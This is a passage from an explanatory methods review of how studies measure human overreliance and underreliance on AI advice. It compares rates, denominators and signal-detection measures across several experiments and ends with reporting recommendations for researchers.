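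A mixed-effects model cannot make up for having too few cases. With only four cases, any estimate of the variation between them is very rough. If the case effects are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

The simple model also assumes that an explanation has the same effect, in log-odds, on every case. But an explanation might expose one error and make another more convincing. Judd and colleagues show how to account for this with random slopes, which let the effect of a condition vary across cases. If an explanation's effect on the overreliance rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, an estimate of its average effect from four error cases has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people take part.

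Comparing two interfaces on the same errors is still easier than estimating an overreliance rate. A tempting error raises the rate in both groups, so much of its influence cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other, leaving only the differences in how the interfaces affect each case.

### Errors early and late in a session

When there are few errors, their timing also matters. Zhang and colleagues suspected that long sessions tire participants and cause some of the overreliance that studies report. Their 47 participants each classified 50 short biographies into five professions. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with one AI error in each, and randomised the order of the blocks. This let them track the overreliance rate through the session while keeping AI accuracy at 80%.

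Some participants completed all ten blocks in one session. Others received one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some participants saw explanations, which were given as highlighted words.

In the researchers' regression, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last, except in the group with short sessions and no explanations, where it fell slightly. In the single-session group, participants spent about 14 seconds less on the last biography than on the first. Agreement with the AI's advice overall, which was mostly right, rose by about 11 points over the 50 biographies. Participants therefore seem to have become more willing to accept advice in general. They may have been tired, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they may also have come to trust the AI more with experience.

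Short sessions had no clear benefit. The regression found more overreliance with short sessions (p < 0.001), but a test using one overreliance score per participant found no significant difference (p = 0.208). The second test is more trustworthy because the regression used block averages as its data points, although the ten averages for each group came from the same dozen or so people. If one group happened to include a few unusually trusting participants, all ten of its averages would be too high.

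The rise over time is less vulnerable to this problem because every participant went through all ten blocks. But each average came from about 12 answers and had a standard error of roughly 14 points. Zhang and colleagues advise caution because of the small sample. They also doubt that the short sessions were less tiring, because participants complained about the number of sessions.

If the trend is real, a study with four errors near the start would find less overreliance than one with the same people and the same errors near the end. Randomising the order for each participant removes this bias from group averages, but it adds noise to individual scores because some people get most of their errors early and others late.

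In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when a single error appeared. Their 364 participants saw an AI classify 14 images, either as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, in which it flagged something harmless. The false alarm was either severe or minor. Participants learned the correct classification after each image and rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 at the end.

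| | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error at a random point | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, and minor errors made almost no difference. The effect of timing depended on severity (p = 0.005), but this result weakened when Freel and colleagues left out the groups without errors (p = 0.08). Neither group in the last column saw an error, yet their averages differ by 0.14 points, which gives an idea of how much these averages vary for other reasons. None of the pairwise comparisons the paper lists as significant compares a severe last error with a severe first one.

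These are trust ratings, so they do not show whether participants accepted wrong classifications. With one error trial, each person's overreliance rate can only be 0% or 100%. The timing of an error could also affect reliance differently from trust. A mistake on the first image could make people more careful on every later case if they learn of it, while a mistake on the last image has no later advice to affect. In a study with feedback and four errors, the response to the fourth may therefore depend on what happened after the first three.

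### More errors or longer sessions

To get more error trials per person, researchers must either make the AI less accurate or show more cases. The table's reliability figures use the earlier example, in which true rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Error trials | Reliability | Cases needed at 80% AI accuracy | Cases needed at 95% AI accuracy | AI accuracy if the session stays at 20 cases |
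|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 100 | 400 | 0% |

Lowering the AI's accuracy can change the behaviour the study is meant to measure, since people follow a worse AI less once they notice its errors. Keeping accuracy at 80% requires long sessions to collect enough error trials. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took about 23 minutes for 50 biographies and a questionnaire. At the same pace, 20 error trials would require 100 biographies and take about three quarters of an hour. If overreliance rises during a session, the longer study would estimate its rate more precisely but also increase it.

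When an AI is very accurate, a study may include too few errors to score individual participants. At 95% accuracy, even 80 cases contain only four errors. Researchers can still estimate a group's average by giving many participants a few errors each from a large pool. To study individuals, they would probably have to spread the cases over several days, or oversample errors and accept that the results describe reliance on a less accurate AI.

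## Comparing studies and re-analysing their data

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an overreliance rate of 1.7% and an underreliance rate of 3.9% from two trivia tournaments. The table compares these rates with those from three other experiments. The biography rates are for people who saw no explanations, and the rates from *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* are for the neutral presentation of the AI.

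| Study | AI accuracy (a) | Unaided accuracy (h) | Source of the AI's errors | Error trials | Rates | Cases in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 50% | 55.5% | A classifier's own errors, oversampled | 8 per person | RAIR 29.6%, RSR 71.9% | RAIR: first answer wrong, advice right. RSR: first answer right, advice wrong |
| Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, biographies | 73.7% | 34% (hard) to 93% (easy) on the error trials | A classifier's own errors, filtered with volunteers | 5 per person | Overreliance 21% (easy), 48% (medium), 74% (hard) | All cases with wrong advice |
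| *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* | 36% | 64% | A script that always contradicted the person | One for each right first answer | 24.2% of right answers abandoned, 26.3% of wrong answers corrected | All right first answers, all wrong first answers |
| Gor and colleagues, trivia | 59.4% | 42.8% | AI agents' own errors on questions written to be hard | About 65 per team | Overreliance 1.7%, underreliance 3.9% | Overreliance: all right first answers. Underreliance: wrong first answers |

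The hotel participants gave up 28.1% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. The trivia players' rate of 1.7% has a different denominator, because Gor and colleagues divide by every right first answer, including the many cases where the AI agreed with it and could not mislead anyone. The roughly 16-fold gap between the two rates therefore overstates how much better the trivia players resisted bad advice. If the hotel participants' first answers were equally accurate on both halves of the reviews, the same denominator would halve their rate to about 14%.

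### One tournament, several rates

The tournaments involved 16 AI agents and 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. On the questions relevant here, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Choosing between the two AIs' answers at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time.

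Gor and colleagues break down their overreliance rate by whether the two AIs agreed with each other and whether either agreed with the team. The percentages imply that wrong advice led teams away from a right answer 11 times. Their table reports these cases as percentages of different totals.

| Denominator | Cases | Teams misled | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right first answers | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
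| Right first answers where at least one AI was wrong | 245 to 307 | 11 | 3.6% to 4.5% |
| Right first answers that neither AI supported | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

The middle row follows the formula in the paper's appendix, which differs from the definition in its main text. The exact denominator is uncertain. The two AIs gave different answers in 245 cases, so at least one was wrong in each, and they may have agreed on a wrong answer in up to 62 more.

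The last row is the closest equivalent to one minus RSR in a single-AI study, because all the advice in it contradicts a right answer. By this measure, the hotel participants gave up right answers about twice as often as the trivia teams, not 16 times as often. The 12.9% is also based on only eight cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for all the decisions coming from only nine teams.

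The underreliance rate also depends on the denominator. The reported 3.9% is 39 missed chances out of 998 cases. These should be cases where the team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, but 998 seems too many. The paper reports 1,440 decisions, and if 42.8% of the first answers were right, only about 824 were wrong. The paper also states that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which means they missed 5.6%, not 3.9%. The 998 cases may therefore include some where neither AI was right.

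The teams' confidence matters even more. In 820 of the 998 cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of it, and teams missed only 1.1% of these chances. They missed 16.9% when they were confident in a wrong answer. The combined rate therefore mostly describes teams that had little reason to defend their first answer. In an experiment that forces everyone to commit to an answer, guesses from unsure participants look like real disagreements with the AI.

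Gor and colleagues conclude that underreliance was the more common failure. Among confident teams it clearly was, at 16.9% against 1.3% for overreliance. But when neither AI supported the team's first answer, teams gave up 12.9% of their right answers (overreliance) and kept only 2.0% of their wrong ones (underreliance). Even if only half of those wrong answers were real chances to improve, the underreliance rate would be about 4%. Which failure was more common therefore depends on which decisions are compared.

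The breakdown also contradicts Gor and colleagues' claim that overreliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Their figures show that no team was misled in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed and the team had started out right. All 11 errors happened when the AIs gave different answers.

### Applying one calculation to ten datasets

Berger and colleagues avoided mismatched denominators by taking data from earlier experiments and calculating the same rates for each. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks include diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews and predicting re-arrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

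The researchers wanted to compare AI advice with a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer chooses between their answers. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing the answers of people who had judged the same case without AI.

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Disagreements where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up 13%. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. The independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

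The next table applies these percentages to 100 cases, of which 34 are disagreements.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The first person, with AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| An independent second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
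| The AI, always | 21 | 0 | 21 |

In these disagreements, the second person was right more often overall than the first person with AI advice, because the AI was usually right. But the second person let through 53% of the AI's errors, compared with 20% for the first, so an organisation that looked only at wrong advice would prefer the first person. Always following the AI would have produced about as many right answers as asking a second person, although it would have let through every error. These are averages, and the comparison with the AI differs between datasets.

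In signal detection terms, the 34% and 80% imply a discrimination (d′) of about 0.43 and a response bias (c) of about 0.63 towards rejecting advice. The same formulas give the second person a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The second person never saw the advice, so these values describe only how often that person's answers matched the AI's. They still suggest that nearly all of the second person's advantage came from agreeing with the AI more often, rather than from being better at telling when it was right.

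Berger and colleagues attribute the weak results of AI advice to both poor discrimination and too much rejection. In the pooled data, if people kept rejecting advice as readily as they did, their d′ would have to rise from 0.43 to about 1.05 to match the second person's 21 right answers. If d′ stayed at 0.43, they could get 21.5 right by accepting far more advice (91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice). Most researchers would call people who did this badly overreliant.

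### What the averages combine

The ten datasets contribute very unequally. For each dataset, the table lists the AI's accuracy, how much higher final accuracy was with the independent second person than with AI advice, and how often the procedure needed that second person.

| Dataset | AI accuracy (a) | Advantage over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
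| Deceptive hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Re-arrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, Vodrahalli and colleagues | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfakes | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, Chanda and colleagues | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Bowel lesions, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
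| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Bowel lesions, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

Berger and colleagues put the average advantage at 4.45 points. A simple average of the ten datasets is 3.4 points, while weighting each dataset by its number of cases gives 4.5. This suggests that the re-arrest study, which supplies more than half of the cases, has a large influence on the published average. The 77% for AI accuracy, however, matches a simple average of the datasets, so a calculation that combines the two figures, as the table of 34 disagreements does, is approximate.

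The datasets also differed sharply in d′ and c, and two of them show why one remedy will not suit every task. Berger and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy of their procedure from h and a, on the assumption that errors are independent and that both people are equally accurate:

**Final accuracy with a second person = h·a + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a**

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right.

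For the deceptive hotel reviews, h was 51% and a was 87%, so the formula gives 69%. People who accepted all advice would reach 87% without judging any of it. The main problem was that people were reluctant to follow a much better AI. For the book reviews, h was 88% and a was 84%, so the formula gives 95%. People's bias was already close to neutral. If they had no bias, matching the second person would require them to accept 88% of right advice and reject 88% of wrong advice in disagreements, which takes a d′ of about 2.35. They could not match the second person just by accepting more or less advice in general.

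This model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. These included groups with explanations and groups split by skill. Much of that success comes from h and a, which Berger and colleagues took from the same data, so the result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new experiment would be.

### Differences that a common formula leaves in place

Calculating d′ and c from cases where the person and the AI disagree separates skill in judging advice (d′) from willingness to accept it (c). It also leaves out AI errors that people would have made on their own. The signal detection model behind these measures assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and that right and wrong advice vary equally in credibility.

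It does not remove the effect of the cases. The second person was right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if human and AI errors were unrelated, so the AI tended to fail on cases that were harder for people too. As in the earlier example with 50 cases, this can lower d′ even if people judge the advice equally well.

The original researchers also chose their cases in different ways. For the book and beer reviews, they picked 50 unambiguous texts so that the AI's accuracy would be close to people's. For the deceptive hotel reviews, they used a held-out test set. A participant who judged 20 of these reviews would see between two and three AI errors on average. A dermatologist picked the images for one of the skin cancer studies. A difference in d′ between these datasets may therefore come from the people, the advice or how the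 cases were chosen.

Even the meaning of "wrong advice" varies. In the headline study, ChatGPT 3.5 answered that it was unsure about 65% of true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting these answers as errors. These answers make up about two thirds of the AI's recorded errors. Ignoring an "unsure" answer takes much less skill than spotting a definite answer that is wrong, but both count as rejecting wrong advice. The bowel lesion data have the same problem because "undefined" advice counts as incorrect.

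In four datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so the people who received advice had no recorded first answer. Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance for each case by comparing the two groups. For example, if 50% of the group without AI disagrees with the advice and agreement is 20 percentage points higher in the group with advice, estimated acceptance is 40%, because agreement rose by 20 of the possible 50 points.

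When the group that saw the advice agreed with it less often than the group that didn't, the researchers set the acceptance rate to zero. This can make people appear to rely on advice that has no effect. Suppose the advice has no effect, but by chance agreement is 20 points higher with advice on one case and 20 points lower on the next. The true average acceptance is zero, but the method gives 40% and 0%, an average of 20%. Such chance differences are larger in small groups, and each hotel review had only five judgments per group.

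The bowel lesion studies tested the same doctors twice, at least two weeks apart. A doctor who changed a diagnosis in the second session may have followed the AI or may have interpreted the video differently. Repeating some cases without AI advice in the second session would show how many diagnoses change anyway.

### Separating how much from which

Guo and colleagues offer a different way to divide up the losses. They take the switch rate (s) as the measure of reliance, then compare the person's score with three others:

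- The baseline is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's own, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses the one more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that good judgement could add. Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of this difference:

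**Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)**

**Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)**

Suppose a person and an AI are each right in 70 of 100 cases. They disagree in 40 cases, and each is right in 20 of those. The baseline is 70. If the ideal decision-maker can always pick the right answer when the two disagree, the benchmark is 90.

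The participant follows the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 24 times would follow all 20 correct recommendations and four incorrect ones, and would score 86. The participant follows 14 correct recommendations and ten incorrect ones, and scores 74. The reliance loss is (90 − 86)/20, or 20%, and the discrimination loss is (86 − 74)/20, or 60%. The participant gained the remaining 20% of the possible improvement.

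This participant accepted half of the wrong advice in disagreements, which many papers would report as overreliance. But by Guo and colleagues' measure, following the AI less often would recover at most a quarter of the participant's loss, because most of it came from following the AI on the wrong cases.

They found this pattern in a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered four-option questions from a law school admission test. The researchers had made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw explanations. People with AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance.

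The re-analysis supports only part of this account. Participants in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker, but this lowered their scores very little, because an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as they did would have scored almost as well as the benchmark. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people see when the AI is likely to fail, rather than efforts to lower trust in general.

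The measure removes an important distortion because it judges a reliance level by how much it lowers the score. When following and ignoring the AI lead to equal scores, no level counts as a serious failure. Researchers can also weight errors differently, for example by scoring a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. However, they need the person's own answer, or a good estimate of it, and the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's. The framework does not cover numerical estimates.

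### Limits of the split

The two losses are not pure measures of bias and skill. Suppose two people in the example cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If one always follows the AI and the other follows it in a random half of disagreements, both score 70.

For the person who always follows the AI, the constrained benchmark is also 70, because an ideal decision-maker who must always follow has no choices left, so the whole loss counts as reliance loss. For the person who follows half of the time, the constrained benchmark is 90, because following exactly 20 times allows a perfect score, so the whole loss counts as discrimination loss. A designer who acted on these results would give the two people opposite kinds of help, even though they have the same score and the same lack of skill.

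The results also depend on what the ideal decision-maker could know. Suppose half of the AI's 20 errors in the example's disagreements look exactly like right advice. The ideal decision-maker then follows the AI on those ten cases too, and the benchmark falls from 90 to 80. With the same decisions, the participant who scores 74 has now gained 40% of the possible improvement instead of 20%. The benchmark is therefore higher when the experimenter picks errors that people can detect than when the errors are undetectable.

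When the benchmark is close to the baseline, the shares become unstable. Guo and colleagues found this in the deceptive hotel review data from Lai and Tan (2019), which Berger and colleagues also use. The AI was so much better than people that human answers could add almost nothing. If good judgement could add only one point, a score two points lower would appear as a 200% loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Both teams' analyses indicate that these participants should have followed the AI more.

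### Influence on clinicians

The same question arises in medicine. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue in *Under what influence* (February 2026) that high agreement between doctors and AI does not show whether the AI changed anything, though it can look like successful adoption. They define influence as the capacity of a system's output to change the user's mind, including how confident the user feels. They applied a set of influence measures to four studies covering MRI scans, ECGs, X-rays and endoscopy, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions.

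Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but much of this agreement could occur even if the AI had no influence on the clinicians. A clinician with h = 0.9 who never looks at an AI with a = 0.88 will agree with it in about 80% of two-option cases. Campagner and colleagues found the most influence in the X-ray study, with an index of 0.27. In the MRI study, clinicians stuck to their first answers so much that it reduced the benefit they could get from the AI.

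The paper measures this self-anchoring with an odds ratio, which compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often right advice corrects them. A value above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer is more common. The MRI value was 6.94, or at most about seven uncorrected errors for each corrected one. A similar ratio compares the right answers people give up after wrong advice with those they keep.

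These ratios remove the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, as RAIR and RSR do. The person's accuracy still affects them slightly, because the denominator of each odds is the number of all other cases in the study. For a person who switches in 30% of disagreements with an AI that is right in 75% of cases, the self-anchoring ratio is 2.7 when the person's accuracy (h) is 0.6 and 2.4 when it is 0.9.

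Other measures in the framework divide changed decisions by all recommendations, so they depend more strongly on accuracy. Someone with the same switching habit would then change their decision after 13.5% of recommendations at h = 0.6, but only 9% at h = 0.9, because a more accurate person disagrees with the AI less often. This percentage is the right measure for a hospital that wants to know how many decisions a system changes. If it were used to compare how open specialists and trainees are to advice, it would make the specialists look more stubborn than they are.

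All of these measures also assume that the advice caused the change, but a clinician who looks at a scan a second time may notice something new without the AI's help. Every ratio depends on how people behave when they disagree with the AI, so it still reflects how hard those scans or recordings were.

### When less overreliance is only less reliance

The measures above matter most when researchers evaluate an intervention. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues tested interventions for people using advice from large language models and found that when overreliance fell, useful reliance fell too.

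The ratio of the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice removes errors that people would have made alone, and it is 1 for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. However, it also rises when people become more reluctant to accept advice, even if they are no better at telling right from wrong, so it does not measure discrimination alone.

A person with d′ = 1 and a neutral bias (c = 0) accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2.2. If a warning raises c to 1 and leaves d′ unchanged, the person accepts 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, and the ratio more than doubles to 4.6. But if the AI is right in half of disagreements, the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly falls from 69% to 62%. Reporting either both acceptance rates or d′ and c would reveal the problem.

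Like its two parts, the ratio depends on the cases, so ratios of 3 in one study and 2 in another do not show which intervention worked better.

### What a study needs to report

Most of these difficulties arise because a published rate compresses several counts into one number. A study would be much easier to compare with others if it reported the following:

- The number of cases in each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, for each experimental group. Readers can calculate every rate in this section's first table from these counts, except when a task has more than two options. They then also need to know how often the person's wrong answer was the same as the AI's.
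- The exact denominator of each rate, as a formula and as a number of cases. The tournament's 1.7% and 12.9% are both correct, and only the number of cases shows why they differ.
- Unaided accuracy, separately for the cases with right and wrong advice. A single average hides how far people and the AI fail on the same cases.
- The AI's accuracy in the experiment, its accuracy in normal use, and whatever participants knew or learned about either.
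- How the researchers chose the AI's errors, and whether they counted answers such as "unsure" as errors.
- For each error, how many people choose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it.
- The number of error trials per participant, the number of different errors in the whole study, and when they appeared.
- Whether people answered before seeing the advice, how much time passed before the final answer, and whether they could say that they had no answer. If they saw several AIs, the study should report which ones supported the first answer.
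- How much participants earned or lost for each kind of decision, and whether they received feedback.
- How the researchers averaged over people and cases, and what they did with participants who had no cases to count. In the data of Berger and colleagues, weighting by cases instead of datasets changes the average advantage by about a point.
- The individual decisions, with anonymous labels for participants and cases. Guo and colleagues could carry out their re-analyses only because three other teams gave them such data. Gor and colleagues have released theirs, so other researchers can check which cases the 998 in the underreliance rate include.
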